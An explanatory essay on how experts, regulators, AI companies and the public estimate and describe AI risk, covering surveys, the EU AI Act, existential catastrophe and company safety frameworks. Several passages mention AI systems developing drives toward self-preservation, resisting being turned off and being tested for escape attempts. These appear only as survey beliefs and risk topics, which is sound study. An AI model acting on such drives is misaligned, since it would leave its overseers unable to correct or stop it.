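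The estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question, but the experts' median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times as high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. The Delphi figures are also means, while the others in the table are medians or derived from medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median.

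Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five severity levels might put 20 in each, giving catastrophe a 20% chance. The Delphi experts did not simply do this, since their average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49, and an even split would have given 3.0. Still, listing catastrophe as one of five options may produce higher estimates than asking for odds of "1 in X", a format that greatly lowered the public's estimates in the tournament organisers' follow-up.

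The definition probably explains more of the difference than anything else, but only an experiment could show how much. Researchers could randomly assign experts from one panel to use either the tournament's definition or the Delphi study's, and to answer using either a single probability or five boxes.

News reports can omit the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents the result as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". An expert who expected a $100 billion loss and no deaths would also have contributed to that 20%.

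### Why the 18 probabilities don't add up

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding them gives 180%, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% |
| They can happen only if AI progress is rapid, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance | 20% |
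| They are independent | 85% |

Each risk has a 10% chance in all three rows. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the risks to be correlated. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, so someone who accepted all the averages would have to put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more.

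The categories also overlap. Suppose a company rushes to release an AI before its rivals do, and someone uses it to make a biological weapon that kills two million people. This disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities, weapons and failure of governance. Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios must not overlap, so that no disaster is counted twice. The list mixes hazards, such as dangerous capabilities, with causes, such as competition, and harms, such as lost privacy. It is useful for asking experts what worries them, but an analyst would have to turn it into separate scenarios before calculating a total.

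The sum of 1.8 is the average number of the 18 risks that would cause a catastrophe, however the risks are related. If they always happened together, though, there would be a 90% chance that none would cause one and a 10% chance that all 18 would.

### What experts disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers about the beliefs behind their views on AI risk. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. A P(doom) from either group may largely reflect a general view of AI as a tool or an agent.

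Concern about catastrophic risks also did not always go with a high estimate of their probability. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and still find most published estimates too high.

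Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the safety literature better were more worried. Another term, "scalable oversight", means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

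Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing this research. The survey doesn't establish that, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field also gave participants short texts, some of them warnings about AI, but these barely changed participants' opinions. About one in ten of the people invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

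### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves them no room to describe a danger in their own way.

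The objection is strongest for questions about the final outcome. Much of the risk depends on how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, and someone who designs image-recognition software may know little about that. But the same researcher may be well placed to judge whether a particular ability is likely to appear soon.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers to it by hand.

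| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

One survey concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median of 5%, because the survey measured what worries researchers most, while AI Impacts measured how likely they think extinction is. If every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction but worried more about criminals using it now, none of them would name existential risk as their main worry. A person could also name extinction as their main worry and still consider it very unlikely.

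The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Karanam also found that people who mentioned misuse rarely said what kind they meant. "Malicious use" could mean a fake video or an engineered pandemic, and only the pandemic would belong in an estimate of catastrophe.

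Worry and expected harm differed in the Delphi study too. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them, relying too much on AI ranked eighth of 24, but it ranked twentieth by average severity. A government using such a ranking to prioritise risks would need to know whether it measured worry or expected harm.

### Making the estimates checkable

An estimate is easier to check if it specifies an event, a date and who will decide whether the event has happened. People checking the Delphi study's estimates could agree by 2030 on whether a single disaster had killed a million people, but they might argue indefinitely about whether AI had caused a "global breakdown of truth and trust". Separate probabilities for deaths, financial losses and other harms would let researchers score the clear cases. Each question should also specify whether to count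 all the harm connected with AI or only the harm that AI adds.

Precise questions can leave out events that matter. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

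An answer can also be precise without being a probability. LEAP once asked experts what share of its panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress". Critics pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

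LEAP's experts also forecast quantities that will soon be measured, such as losses from cyber-enabled crime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in such losses in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the corresponding forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. Comparing these forecasts with later FBI figures can test what experts believe about AI and crime, but only imperfectly, because the FBI counts only reported losses and doesn't separate those that AI caused. A forecast could turn out right even if the expert was wrong about AI's effect.

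To connect such results to catastrophe, experts would have to say in advance how much each result would change their long-term estimates, as in the earlier blackout example. Suppose an expert said that losses above $90 billion in 2031 would double their probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. If losses then passed that level but the expert's estimate stayed the same, others could ask why.

Researchers will be able to partly check the Delphi estimates in September 2030. Suppose none of the 18 risks has caused a catastrophe by then. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance of five years without a catastrophe was only 15%, so the estimates would look too high. If the risks always happen together, that chance was 90%, and researchers would have learned very little. So the experts would need to say now how closely they think the risks are connected.

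## How much the size of the harm should count

Two people can agree on how likely every AI disaster is and how bad each would be, and still disagree about which AI systems are high-risk if they combine probability and severity differently. This classification has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 bans some systems as too risky, imposes duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" ones, and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

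The EU AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of ..." with the severity of the harm, but doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the European Commission hasn't explained it either, in its original impact assessment or in later guidelines, and compare several readings of the definition.

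### Three ways to combine probability and severity

The most familiar reading of risk is expected loss, or probability times severity. A regulator taking a severity-first approach estimates probabilities only for systems that could do serious damage, which saves effort because probabilities are often hard to estimate. Under a probability-first approach, the regulator examines severity only where harm is likely enough.

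Suppose one AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant and another plans routes for delivery vans. The numbers and cut-offs below are invented.

| | Chemical plant | Delivery vans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident in a year | 0.1% | 50% |
| Deaths if it happens | 500 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected loss: high-risk above 0.75 deaths | Not high-risk | High-risk |
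| Severity-first: at least 100 deaths, then at least a 0.01% chance | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Probability-first: at least a 10% chance, then at least one death | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The order of the two steps, which Gasiola and colleagues stress, matters only if the cut-offs change with it. If every system had to reach both 100 deaths and a 10% chance, the regulator would get the same list either way. But a regulator who cares most about severity will usually set a low cut-off for probability at the second step, as in the table.

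Each method can miss a serious risk. Under expected loss, a possible massacre can count as a minor risk because it is improbable. The severity-first regulator never examines the vans, even if 1,000 firms use the same system and about 1,000 people die every year.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity first. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, whatever the probability of harm. Its list of high-risk uses also includes only those that could have severe effects. Probability is considered later, when a company may take its own system off the list if it poses no significant risk.

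The list of high-risk uses supports the severity-first reading better than the facial recognition ban does. A facial recognition camera scans everyone who walks past, so the intrusion on their privacy is practically certain, and a regulator who used expected loss could also rate the risk as very high.

Benefits also count under the Act. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is the same in both cases, but Gasiola and colleagues explain that the better purpose moves the system from the banned category to the high-risk one. They conclude that the Act weighs the expected harm against the system's purpose, and then the harm that regulation would prevent against the cost of regulating.

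This is a sensible way to make a decision, and it resembles Kaplan and Garrick's view that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available option. But it makes "high-risk" in the Act partly a judgment about what to do about a system. A system that is high-risk under EU law isn't necessarily likely to hurt anyone, and wouldn't necessarily do more damage than one in a lower category.

### One conversation or a million

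A probability also depends on the event it describes. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean that there is a 40% chance it will rain at some point tomorrow, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. Gasiola and colleagues apply this to AI, where the event could be harm in one interaction or in at least one interaction during a year.

Suppose a chatbot has a one in a million chance of seriously harming someone in each conversation, and people have a million conversations with it in a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm is:

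1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With five million conversations, the probability of harm is over 99%. A probability-first regulator with a cut-off of 10% would ignore the chatbot when looking at one conversation but investigate the same chatbot when looking at a year.

Expected loss is less sensitive to whether the analyst adds up conversations or starts with the whole year. A million conversations, each with a one in a million chance of harm, produce one harm on average either way. A company can still make the expected loss look small by reporting it per conversation, so the figure has to cover everyone who uses the system over a stated period.

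The average can also be the same whether the harms happen independently or all together. Suppose the danger is a faulty update that would harm someone in all million conversations that year, and the chance of releasing it is one in a million. Each conversation still has a one in a million chance of harm, and the average is still one harm a year. But the chance of any harm during the year is now one in a million, instead of 63% when the harms are independent, and a release would cause a million harms. A severity-first regulator would be more concerned about the update, and a probability-first regulator about the independent harms.

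### Choosing the convenient reading

The AI Act leaves much of this assessment to the companies it regulates, which save money if their systems fall into a lower risk category. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation of risk gives the result it wants.

A company could, for example, treat probability purely as the share of past cases in which harm occurred. If it has recorded no harm, it can report zero probability, and therefore zero risk. But, as with tests for escape attempts, finding no harm in 1,000 conversations is weak evidence that there will be none in a million. Treating probability this way also gives the company a reason to collect as little data as possible.

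Companies can also choose which end of a range to report. A cautious assessor uses the highest plausible probability, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation uses the lowest. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, because no single one suits every case. That would make it easier to notice when a company picks the estimate that suits it, but the regulator would still have to decide which estimate determines the category, or the company could publish all of them and rely on the lowest.

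They warn about incentives but don't show that companies have done this. Still, an assessor can reduce the temptation by settling the event, the period and how to treat missing data before seeing the results.

### Harms without a price

To calculate an expected loss, an analyst has to measure different harms in the same unit, usually money. Money works reasonably well for damaged property but badly for harm to free expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment, the Commission concluded that it couldn't quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

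Courts sometimes put a price on a violated right. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that award is little help in estimating the harm to a society in which people avoid certain topics because someone may be monitoring them.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead. When a court decides that one right outweighs another in a particular case, it reveals part of its ranking of harms, and many such decisions could reveal more of it. But calculating an expected loss requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

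Suppose an assessor sorts harms into four levels. System A has a 10% chance of causing a level 4 harm, and system B has a 30% chance of causing a level 2 harm.

| Numbers given to levels 1 to 4 | System A | System B | Greater expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 100 | 3 | A |

Both sets of numbers are consistent with the ranking, but they lead to opposite conclusions. To choose between them, the assessor has to know what chance of a level 4 harm would be as bad as a level 2 harm that is sure to happen. Court decisions rarely show this, because courts mostly compare harms that have already happened. Severity-first assessment avoids part of the problem, since its first step needs only a ranking and a cutoff. That may be one reason it appeals to people who work on rights.

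### How large is the loss of humanity's future?

Counting deaths doesn't settle how bad human extinction would be, even though deaths seem easier to measure than violations of rights. About 8 billion people would die, but many people who worry about extinction also count everyone who would otherwise have lived later. If there would have been 100 trillion of them, including them makes the loss about 12,500 times as large.

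Researchers use "existential catastrophe" for extinction and for other outcomes of similar size, but it isn't obvious which outcomes qualify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) begins with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults with it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so only an early extinction counts as a catastrophe. And if our descendants evolved into a different species and lived well, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not be a disaster.

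A better definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It still leaves out a nuclear war whose few survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship that keeps most people miserable. Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event about as bad or worse.

This benchmark works only if early extinction is enormously bad. Early extinction is that bad if the value of the future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. It may not be if what matters is how events affect particular people, since people who never exist can't be deprived of life. Someone who gives great priority to preventing suffering may not think extinction is bad at all. So two people who agree on the probability of extinction can still differ by a factor of thousands in their estimates of its expected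 loss.

Greaves also separates judging a catastrophe by what it eventually leads to from judging it by what people can expect at the time. Suppose a dictator uses AI to take over the world. Judged by its results, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts forever, but probably not if it collapses after ten years, and nobody can know on the day of the takeover which will happen. The second approach measures how much the takeover lowers the expected value of the future. If there is a 90% chance that the regime is permanent, and permanence would destroy 80% of that value, the takeover immediately lowers the expected value by at least 72%.

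A forecasting question that defines existential catastrophe by its eventual results might stay open for centuries after the event. If the question used expected value instead, judges could resolve it immediately, but only if they already agreed about how long the regime would last and what would be lost.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

A possible loss this large can dominate the calculation even if its probability is tiny. Greaves notes that reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe "by even a tiny amount" could plausibly have very high expected value.

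Suppose a donor can pay for vaccinations that are certain to save 50,000 people, or for an AI safety project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If humanity will have another 100 trillion people if it avoids extinction, the project saves 100,000 future lives on average. The project therefore reduces expected loss more, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

Many people think this shows a flaw in the method. Nobody can tell a one in a billion effect from a one in a trillion effect, and if the effect is one in a trillion, the project preserves only 100 lives. Its supporters could then restore their case by imagining a future with a thousand times as many people. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let ever smaller chances of ever larger stakes override everything else.

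The main reply is that ignoring tiny probabilities can be worse. If ten million donors could each lower the probability of extinction by a further one in a billion, together they could lower it by one percentage point. If each ignored an effect that small, none of that reduction would happen. The same problem arises with the chatbot, because someone who ignores every one-in-a-million chance will ignore the risk from each conversation and so miss the 63% chance of harm during the year.

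Expected value also does not require people to worry about every imaginable disaster. In Greaves's example, helping someone across the road could lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. But not helping is just as likely to lead to one, so the two possibilities cancel out, as in Hansson's test of alternative effects.

A donor needs a reason to think the AI safety project's effects don't cancel out too. If the project has a 51% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, it preserves 2,000 lives on average instead of 100,000, and the vaccinations are the better choice. So the donor needs to know whether the project is more likely to help than to hurt, and can't learn that by multiplying by a larger future population.

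Some people avoid the problem by limiting how bad any outcome can count as being, so that tiny probabilities of enormous losses no longer dominate. But near the limit, an extra billion deaths makes almost no difference to the assessment.

For AI risk as a whole, the debate about tiny probabilities matters less than people often suppose, because most estimates aren't tiny. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were among the more sceptical groups, and their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is about 30 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. Someone who accepts that estimate doesn't need a view on fanaticism to think it would be worth spending a lot of money to reduce the risk.

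### Where laws draw the line

Lawmakers can avoid valuing the whole future by choosing a minimum harm that counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they deal with them. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law's threshold as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't put a number on how likely such an event has to be.

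A fixed line is easier to apply than the term "severe harm", but it treats harms on either side very differently. Ten accidents that killed 40 people each would not count, although they would kill 400 people in total. The line also puts an accident that kills 60 people in the same category as human extinction. A company can use it to decide which scenarios to assess, but not to rank them.

At the threshold, $1 billion of damage counts the same as 50 deaths, or $20 million per death. In the Delphi study's top category, the figure was $100,000 per death. Combining deaths and money in one threshold implies a price on a life, though neither group meant to set one.

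Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies with the most advanced models should estimate both probability and severity, but can choose the format. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code accepts a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define this.

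SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity but none for probability, while the EU code covers both but lets companies describe either in words. A regulator under the EU code could receive "unlikely" from one company and "0.1–1%" from another, and be unable to tell whose model is riskier.

### What companies' risk levels measure

Regulators in older industries use numerical risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These rules specify an event, a unit of exposure and a probability.

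AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

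OpenAI's framework defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above SB 53's threshold but below OpenAI's. The framework also lists the associated risk separately from the capability. For the High level in biology, the risk is that terrorist attacks with biological weapons become significantly more likely and more frequent. OpenAI says it evaluates the likelihood of severe harm when people use a model, taking safeguards into account, but the levels don't include a probability.

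OpenAI applied these levels to its model Astra. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September the company had decided that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both announcements describe what Astra can do, which is only the starting point for estimating the risk. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

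Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses thresholds of capability or usage. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It is closer to a threshold for risk than one based on ability alone, because a model can cross it partly because of how people use it. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model will not make users "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard refers to probability but doesn't specify how large an increase is significant.

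Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate documents. Anthropic can therefore correctly report a risk as catastrophic under California law even if it is not catastrophic under the company's own policy.

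Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework and says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Its assessments include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels", also defined by capability, in some areas.

### If a capability is only a source of risk

Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are hazards, meaning sources of risk, and that capability tests measure neither the probability nor the severity of harm.

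Suppose two companies have equally capable hacking models. One gives its model to 1,000 users, and the other to 10 million. If one user in a million attempts a major attack and a tenth of attempts succeed, the first company should expect 0.0001 successful attacks and the second should expect one. The risk differs by a factor of 10,000, even though both models are at the same capability level. A weaker model just below the threshold for that level, with half the success rate and 10 million users, would lead to 0.5 successful attacks on average, so it would be far more dangerous than the stronger model with 1,000 users.

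Capability thresholds are still useful, because companies can test a model's abilities before release, when they can't yet observe how people will misuse it. A low result can also be more informative than a high one. A model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon adds nothing to the risk by that route, however many people use it, whereas the risk from a model that can help may be large or small. But a low result is reassuring only if the test brought out the model's full ability and that ability is necessary for the harm. In the invoice fraud example, small improvements at several steps doubled the losses, though no single improvement looked important.

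It makes sense to use a threshold to trigger safeguards and further analysis, much as a severity-first regulator uses the size of the possible harm. OpenAI's framework goes further for the Critical level and requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can justify halting without estimating a probability if the possible harm is bad enough and the downsides of pausing are small enough. But it can't use the threshold to work out how much to spend on safeguards, or whether they have reduced the risk enough.

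Companies can also make the same danger look large or small by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to attackers and together create a 5% chance of a catastrophe. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another. Each company could then truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the 5% risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that judging models by this added risk, called marginal risk, can let the total rise unnoticed.

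Anthropic addresses this in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, to acknowledge significant risks even if its own contribution is small, and to explain whether the benefits justify them. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These are the right topics for a risk assessment, but the policy doesn't require numbers.

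OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, about the risk from a system. It can include a probability, but doesn't have to.

A company could keep its capability thresholds and add an estimate in the form the EU code already accepts. For example, it might estimate a 0.1% to 1% chance that, with its current safeguards and users, a model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people in the next year. The range might be badly wrong, but other people could ask where it came from, compare it with another company's, and calculate whether a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth the price.

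## What the public means by AI risk

Few people outside insurance and engineering describe a danger as a range of probabilities, a number of deaths and a date. Linguists and psychologists have studied what people usually mean when they call something risky, and their findings help interpret surveys about AI.

### "Risk" in ordinary sentences

In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) collected everyday uses of "risk", "safety" and "security", and of "risky", "safe" and "secure". They coded the grammar of each sentence and the words around the term. According to Boholm's doctoral thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, the sentences came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large database of speech and writing. To use invented examples, this kind of coding separates "she took a risk" from "mould is a health risk" and "the risk is 3%".

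Researchers have found that people use "risk" in so many senses that any single definition would be extremely difficult to write. Specialists have mostly defined risk as a quantity, but everyday speakers mostly don't use the word that way and rarely attach a number to it. They do often say "safer" and "riskier", so they treat danger as a matter of degree.

In *Risk and Quantification*, Boholm (2019) checked this on a larger scale, with over 16,000 uses of the noun "risk" in Swedish and English from sources such as news articles, fiction and government agency websites. Again, most uses were not quantitative. Writers who did indicate an amount usually wrote something like "high risk" or "increased risk" rather than giving a figure. Boholm suspects that risk theorists overestimate how much quantities matter to the concept.

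The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from linguistic evidence that technical definitions of risk have had almost no effect on ordinary usage. But examples of how people use the word can't show how they would use it if risk analysts had never existed.

A sentence without a number can still be about likelihood. "There's a risk of rain" means that it might rain. In 1992 the linguists Charles Fillmore and Beryl Atkins analysed how English speakers use "risk" and related words, and treated possible harm and uncertainty about whether it will happen as central to the meaning. They also distinguished running a risk from taking one. Anyone exposed to a danger runs a risk, even unknowingly, but a person takes a risk by deciding to do something. Many complaints about AI companies depend on this difference, because the companies' decisions expose everyone else to the risk.

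Boholm connects the shortage of numbers with fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store both the exact information they receive and its gist, and mostly reason with the gist. For example, if one person reads that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and another reads 10%, a week later both may remember only that AI could kill everyone.

Pollsters often ask whether people see a risk, without asking how likely they think the harm is. According to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of Australians believe that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% could agree, because extinction is possible, or disagree, because it is unlikely. So the 25% is not a probability of extinction, and some of the other 75% may still think extinction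 is possible. The increase suggests that more people are worried, but the poll doesn't show how likely any of them thought extinction was.

### Why perceived risk differs from expected deaths

In the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon, among them Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, began to measure perceived risk, which is how risky people say something is. For a study published in 1978, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants gave 10 to the one they considered least risky and rated the others in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky.

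Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, including whether people face the danger voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it. This way of studying risk became known as the psychometric approach.

The group later compared the League's ratings with those of students and of 15 professional risk assessors. Slovic's article *Perception of Risk* (1987) gives the rankings, in which 1 is the riskiest of the 30.

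| | League of Women Voters | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year. Lay people's rankings differed partly because they didn't know those numbers. In related work, people judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Fatal accidents get more news coverage than fatal strokes and are easier to remember, so people overestimate how common they are.

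When the psychologists asked how many people each item would kill in an average year, the League members and the students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 items, yet they rated it the riskiest. Ignorance of the death toll therefore doesn't explain their ranking. They must have been counting something besides average deaths.

Slovic and colleagues studied how people perceive risk using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. People who call a danger uncontrollable also tend to say that it could kill many people at once, that those exposed didn't choose it, and that its risks and benefits fall on different people. Slovic called this group "dread". A second group, "unknown risk", covers dangers that people see as new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread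 predicted perceived risk, and how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a danger, better than unknown risk did.

Some critics of public opinion see dread as a source of error. If a government spends $100 million to prevent one death from a dreaded chemical when the same money would prevent 50 deaths on the roads, 49 more people die than necessary. Slovic instead saw the lay ratings as evidence of a richer idea of risk, which includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. Suppose a factory's fumes kill one neighbour a year, and one member of a climbing club dies in a fall each year. The expected deaths are equal, but only the climbers chose the danger and get enjoyment in return. It is reasonable to want the government to act on the factory first.

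Decision analysis treats consent and fairness as preferences, so a decision-maker can give more weight to a death that someone else imposed than to one that followed from the victim's own choice. An analyst who leaves consent and fairness out of the decision makes a mistake. It is also a mistake for a citizen to infer from a factory's unfair conduct that its fumes must kill more people than the statistics show.

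Part of the gap may also be a disagreement about facts. The League members and students expected few nuclear deaths in an average year, but many thought a disastrous year could bring more than 10,000. Someone who gives such a year a 1% chance should add at least 100 expected deaths a year, which a question about only an average year leaves out.

The psychometric results also mostly describe averages. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that dread and novelty explain most of the variation when researchers average everyone's ratings of each hazard, but only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. These factors are better at explaining why people in general fear nuclear power more than swimming than at explaining why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does.

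### Rating 71 futures with AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied rating scales of this kind to AI in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, which surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. The journal *AI & Society* published the work in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Each person saw 15 short statements, picked at random from 71, about what AI will do or be in ten years. The statements ranged from alarming ones, such as that AI "destroys humanity", to pleasant ones, such as that it "creates many jobs" or "is humorous".

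Participants rated each statement on six-point scales for how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, and how useful and how positive it would be. A separate question about risk to society got such similar answers that the researchers dropped it. They converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the public rated the statements' risk at 35 and the experts rated it at 19, although the experts considered the statements more likely to come true.

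Ratings of risk and likelihood were at most weakly related, though they should rise together if people judged risk by likelihood. Among the public, the correlation was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Among the experts it was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. Perceived risk was more closely related to perceived benefit. People who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts.

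Psychologists have found this inverse relationship for many technologies, even though risk and benefit often go together in reality, as they do with surgery. A common explanation is that people judge both from a general feeling about the technology. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others found that giving people information only about a technology's benefits changed how risky they thought it was. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people also want their opinions to be consistent.

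Some of the German ratings are hard to explain except as a general feeling.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
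| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 |
| creates many jobs | −31 | 16 | 29 | −21 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | −28 | 15 | −13 |

The public rated AI that creates many jobs as a greater personal risk than AI that threatens their own careers. Some participants had probably retired and had no career to lose, but that doesn't explain why people would see new jobs as a risk. Perhaps participants disliked AI in general, or wondered what kind of jobs it would create.

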